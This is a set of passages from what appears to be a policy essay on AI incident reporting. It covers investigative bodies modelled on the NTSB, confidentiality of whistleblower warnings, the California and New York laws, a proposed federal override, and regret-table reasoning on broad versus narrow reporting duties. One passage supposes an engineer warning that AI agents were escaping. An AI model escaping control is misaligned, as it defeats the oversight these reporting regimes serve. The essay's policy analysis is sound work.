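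Investigators should probably be independent of both. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can't regulate airlines. It lets outside experts and companies take part in its investigations, and companies have a reason to cooperate, since they learn what happened. An AI board could work similarly, though it would need the power to demand logs from a developer that refused to share them.

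When the work is split, a warning given to one office can fail to reach the other in time. If an engineer confidentially told the voluntary office that agents were escaping, the regulator would need to know within hours. The office could pass on the warning without naming the engineer, but that may not hide who reported it if only a few people knew.

Confidentiality also conflicts with the joint essay's call for information to reach the public quickly. An office could promptly publish what failed and how to prevent it, while withholding details that would help an attacker. But it could rarely hide which company was involved.

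### Would early rules be hard to change?

In 2024, Dixon and Frase urged governments to set up reporting while the stakes were still fairly low, and warned that this window was "rapidly closing". *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for transformative AI, goes further, arguing that if such AI may arrive soon, almost any government action that would improve the outcome even slightly is worth taking. It lists reporting rules among the steps governments can take now without greatly hindering innovation.

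That argument goes too far, because a poor early rule can make a better one less likely. When New York narrowed its law, it borrowed California's definition of a critical safety incident and copied parts of the text, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. This spares companies from following two very different laws, but it also means New York has adopted a definition that didn't cover the Hugging Face breach under California's law.

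New York left itself some room to adjust by giving a regulator the power to write rules, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Writing rules is usually faster than passing a new law, but a regulator normally can't change a definition set in the statute, so the legislature may have to make the most important change.

Congress could replace the state rules. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on incident reporting and require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Whether this would help depends on how the final law defines those incidents. Passing a law could also take a long time. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

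The Reason Foundation's plan to start narrow and use the first reports to improve the law is sensible if the law can change quickly. If the change took nearly five years, as the federal cyber reporting rule has, it would come too late in the earlier example of a gradual scenario, which had 36 months of warnings. Starting broad risks leaving the law too broad, because officials rarely volunteer to give up reports they already receive.

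Which mistake is worse depends on whether anyone can act on warnings. In the first regret table, a government stuck with the broad design loses 1 unit if AI turns out to be normal, while one stuck with harm-only reporting loses 6 in the gradual scenario. In the second table, where nobody can act on warnings, being stuck with the broad design is worse. An unsure legislature could pass the broad duty, provide the staff and powers to act on the reports, and have the duty expire after three years unless renewed. California already reviews each year which developers its law covers, and it could review which events they must report at the same time.
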